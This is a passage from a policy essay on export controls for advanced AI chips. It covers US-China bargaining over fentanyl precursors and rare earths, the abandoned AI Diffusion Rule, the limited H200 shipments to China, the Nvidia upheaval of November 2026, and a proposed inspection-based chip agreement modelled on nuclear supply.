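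American law partly makes up for the lack of agreement. Under the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This lets it act when an ally hesitates, but allies resent it, and NATO governments were outraged when the United States used sanctions of this kind during the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno also note that the United States gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to equip their factories in China, putting allied unity ahead of a stricter embargo.

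### Fentanyl chemicals and trade talks

A government trying to control precursor chemicals may have to rely on the exporting country's cooperation. Many of the chemicals used to make fentanyl come from China, where American officials cannot inspect factories or block exports, so they can only offer China incentives or threaten it.

President Trump imposed a tariff on Chinese goods to punish Beijing for failing to curb exports of fentanyl and its ingredients, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown*. Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* reports that he cut the tariff from 20% to 10% when he met President Xi Jinping in Busan in October 2025. Euro2day, a Greek news site, quotes Trump as explaining that Xi had promised to work very hard to limit the chemical exports.

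China has since added chemicals to its controls around the time of each summit. A week after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, it began requiring special licences to send three more fentanyl ingredients to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added two more in September, according to ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The September additions brought the total to 18 and came days before Xi visited Washington, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026).

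Pressure on China evidently had some effect, since it restricted chemicals that companies could previously export to North America more freely. But a longer list of restricted chemicals doesn't show how many shipments Chinese officials have stopped. China also has a reason to add restrictions gradually, because it can offer each new one at the next meeting. If relations worsen, it can stop enforcing the rules without announcing the change.

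The United States has begun to trade its own technology controls in the same way. At Busan it agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule extending its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their subsidiaries. In exchange, China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025). Rare earths are metals required for many high-technology products, and China dominates their supply. The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage over CoCom's members.

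Bargaining over a control gives each side a reason to keep talking, but it makes the control less dependable. A supplier that restricts chips because they are dangerous should not lift the restriction in return for metals. If it does, other suppliers may reasonably wonder why they are giving up sales.

### The rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace separate arrangements with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up three tiers of licensing for advanced chips, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. It was also designed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that countries and companies could get large numbers of chips if they accepted certain safety and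 security conditions. This was the closest the United States had come to offering access to chips in return for accepting controls, as is done with nuclear technology.

When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it promised "a much simpler rule". It sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule therefore remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take in ignoring it.

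The same uncertainty makes planning hard for allies. Chatham House argues that changes in US policy affect industrial plans in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and that middle powers should be wary of depending on AI systems they do not control. The Diffusion Rule might have offended many countries by ranking them, but buyers can at least plan around a strict rule if it lasts.

### How few H200s reached China

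Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China became a formal rule in January. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent US laboratory also had to test the chips before export, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

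The Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 chips, including some made by AMD, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba asked for roughly 950,000 and was allowed 75,000. Tencent was allowed 150,000, although in January 2025 the Pentagon had listed it as a company linked to China's military (Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). The two departments evidently disagreed about how much the link mattered.

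By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* relays a Reuters report that the companies had held back because of guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips. Beijing also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the H200s had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its 25%.

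Financial Express reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the three months to October were $2.4 billion. At $40,000 per chip, the price of an H100, that would be about 60,000 chips, compared with reported orders of more than two million.

Even when Washington allowed chip sales to China, Beijing limited them to protect its own industry. This weakens the argument for selling China chips to keep it dependent. Castro could reply that years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia. He may be right, but Beijing's trust did not return quickly when American policy changed.

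### The upheaval of November 2026

Jensen Huang, who had argued most prominently for selling chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after press reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under American investigation. Nvidia gave no reason when it announced his departure. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that some lawmakers thought the relationship might have endangered national security. Huang said he would cooperate with Nvidia's inquiry, and Beijing denied trying to spy on him.

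Four days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing. It said in a statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This was odd, since Commerce is in charge of export controls. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the statement showed the administration knew Commerce had little credibility. He also worried that Trump seemed hardly aware of the rule just before leaving to meet Xi.

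On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no explanation but created a board committee on national security and export controls. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its list of restricted buyers on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group.

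Within three weeks, the controls had become much stricter, but largely because particular people had gained or lost influence, so other people could reverse the change. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress on 3 November may make it harder for him to make such offers. Rhodium Group expects American policy to stay unsettled, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation.

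China's response was mild at first. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any, and Trump and Xi met amicably in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Beijing has reason to be patient if it thinks Trump will be easier to persuade than his officials. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who calls Trump "Xi's best option".

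The two governments have agreed on less about AI itself. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At Shenzhen they promised more cooperation on AI and on drug control, but China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither country a say over the other's chips. Trump also said in September that he would neither slow American AI nor open it up to China.

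### What the sellers have to lose

The money at stake affects how companies resist a control. The figures below come from the cases described earlier and from Nvidia's recent business.

| Seller | Sales at issue | Compared with the seller's size |
|---|---|---|
| German machine firm supplying Iraq | About 40 million Deutschmarks over several years | About 40 times its annual sales in 1984 |
| Taminco, selling methylamine to Mexico | About $1.6 million for 47 loads | About an hour and a half of sales for Eastman, its later owner |
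| Nvidia, licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion in one quarter | About 2.2% of its data-centre revenue |
| Nvidia, sales affected by the November rule | $44 billion to $62 billion in a year, on one bank's forecast | About 10% to 14% of data-centre revenue at that quarter's rate |

The forecast in the last row is from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, disagreed, saying the rule would not reduce total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

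The German firm had the strongest reason to ignore the risks, because one customer could transform its business. Nvidia has the money and political access to seek a change in the rules, which neither the German firm nor Taminco could realistically do. Huang lobbied before Trump made his decision on the H200.

If Kress is right, controls cost Nvidia little as long as it can sell every chip it makes. That could change if demand outside China fell or production caught up with demand. Nvidia would then have much more reason to want its Chinese customers back and would probably lobby harder.

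### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield's plan, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, would reserve the best chips for countries that meet an international agency's standards. A country refused at first could start buying them once it met the standards. He thinks the chip registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Suppliers in such an agreement would have more leverage than nuclear suppliers, because AI chips fall behind within a few years, while a country that has obtained centrifuges can use them for decades. Buyers who want to stay near the frontier have to keep buying new chips, so suppliers could punish a broken promise by withholding the next generation. Belfield also expects members to refuse chips to any country that tried to attract developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract companies.

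Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and draw the same complaint of unfairness as the nuclear treaty. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify. Inspections would also take time to arrange, as they did for the IAEA, whose model agreement was completed roughly thirteen years after the agency was founded. Companies might object too, as American drug makers did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors could limit themselves to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering, without looking at what customers are computing.

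China is the hardest case. Belfield expects the first version of his agreement to leave it out, but argues that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. The H200 sales were a small test of whether China would buy chips with conditions attached, and it mostly declined. The United States set those conditions, and Beijing might prefer rules that bound both countries. But if it worried about chips that had passed through American territory, it would worry more about chips that sent data to foreign inspectors. Belfield also assumed in 2024 that both American parties would keep supporting the export controls, but fifteen months later Trump approved H200 sales to China.

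Renting out chips may imitate peaceful nuclear supply better than selling them, because the supplier keeps the chips, as a seller of reactor fuel keeps its centrifuges. A columnist in the Hindustan Times argues that letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off that drew business away from Chinese chipmakers and gave the United States a chance to see what passed through data centres in friendly countries. The column offers no evidence that anyone learned much this way. Inspectors would also need to know what a customer was training before the customer downloaded the model, because the data centre cannot take the weights back.

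Countries that make no advanced chips and have no plans to are more likely to accept inspection in return for steady supplies. Like most buyers of nuclear fuel, they want the product more than they want independence from the supplier. Malaysia has already said that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. However, Washington offered such countries similar terms under the Diffusion Rule and abandoned it after four months.
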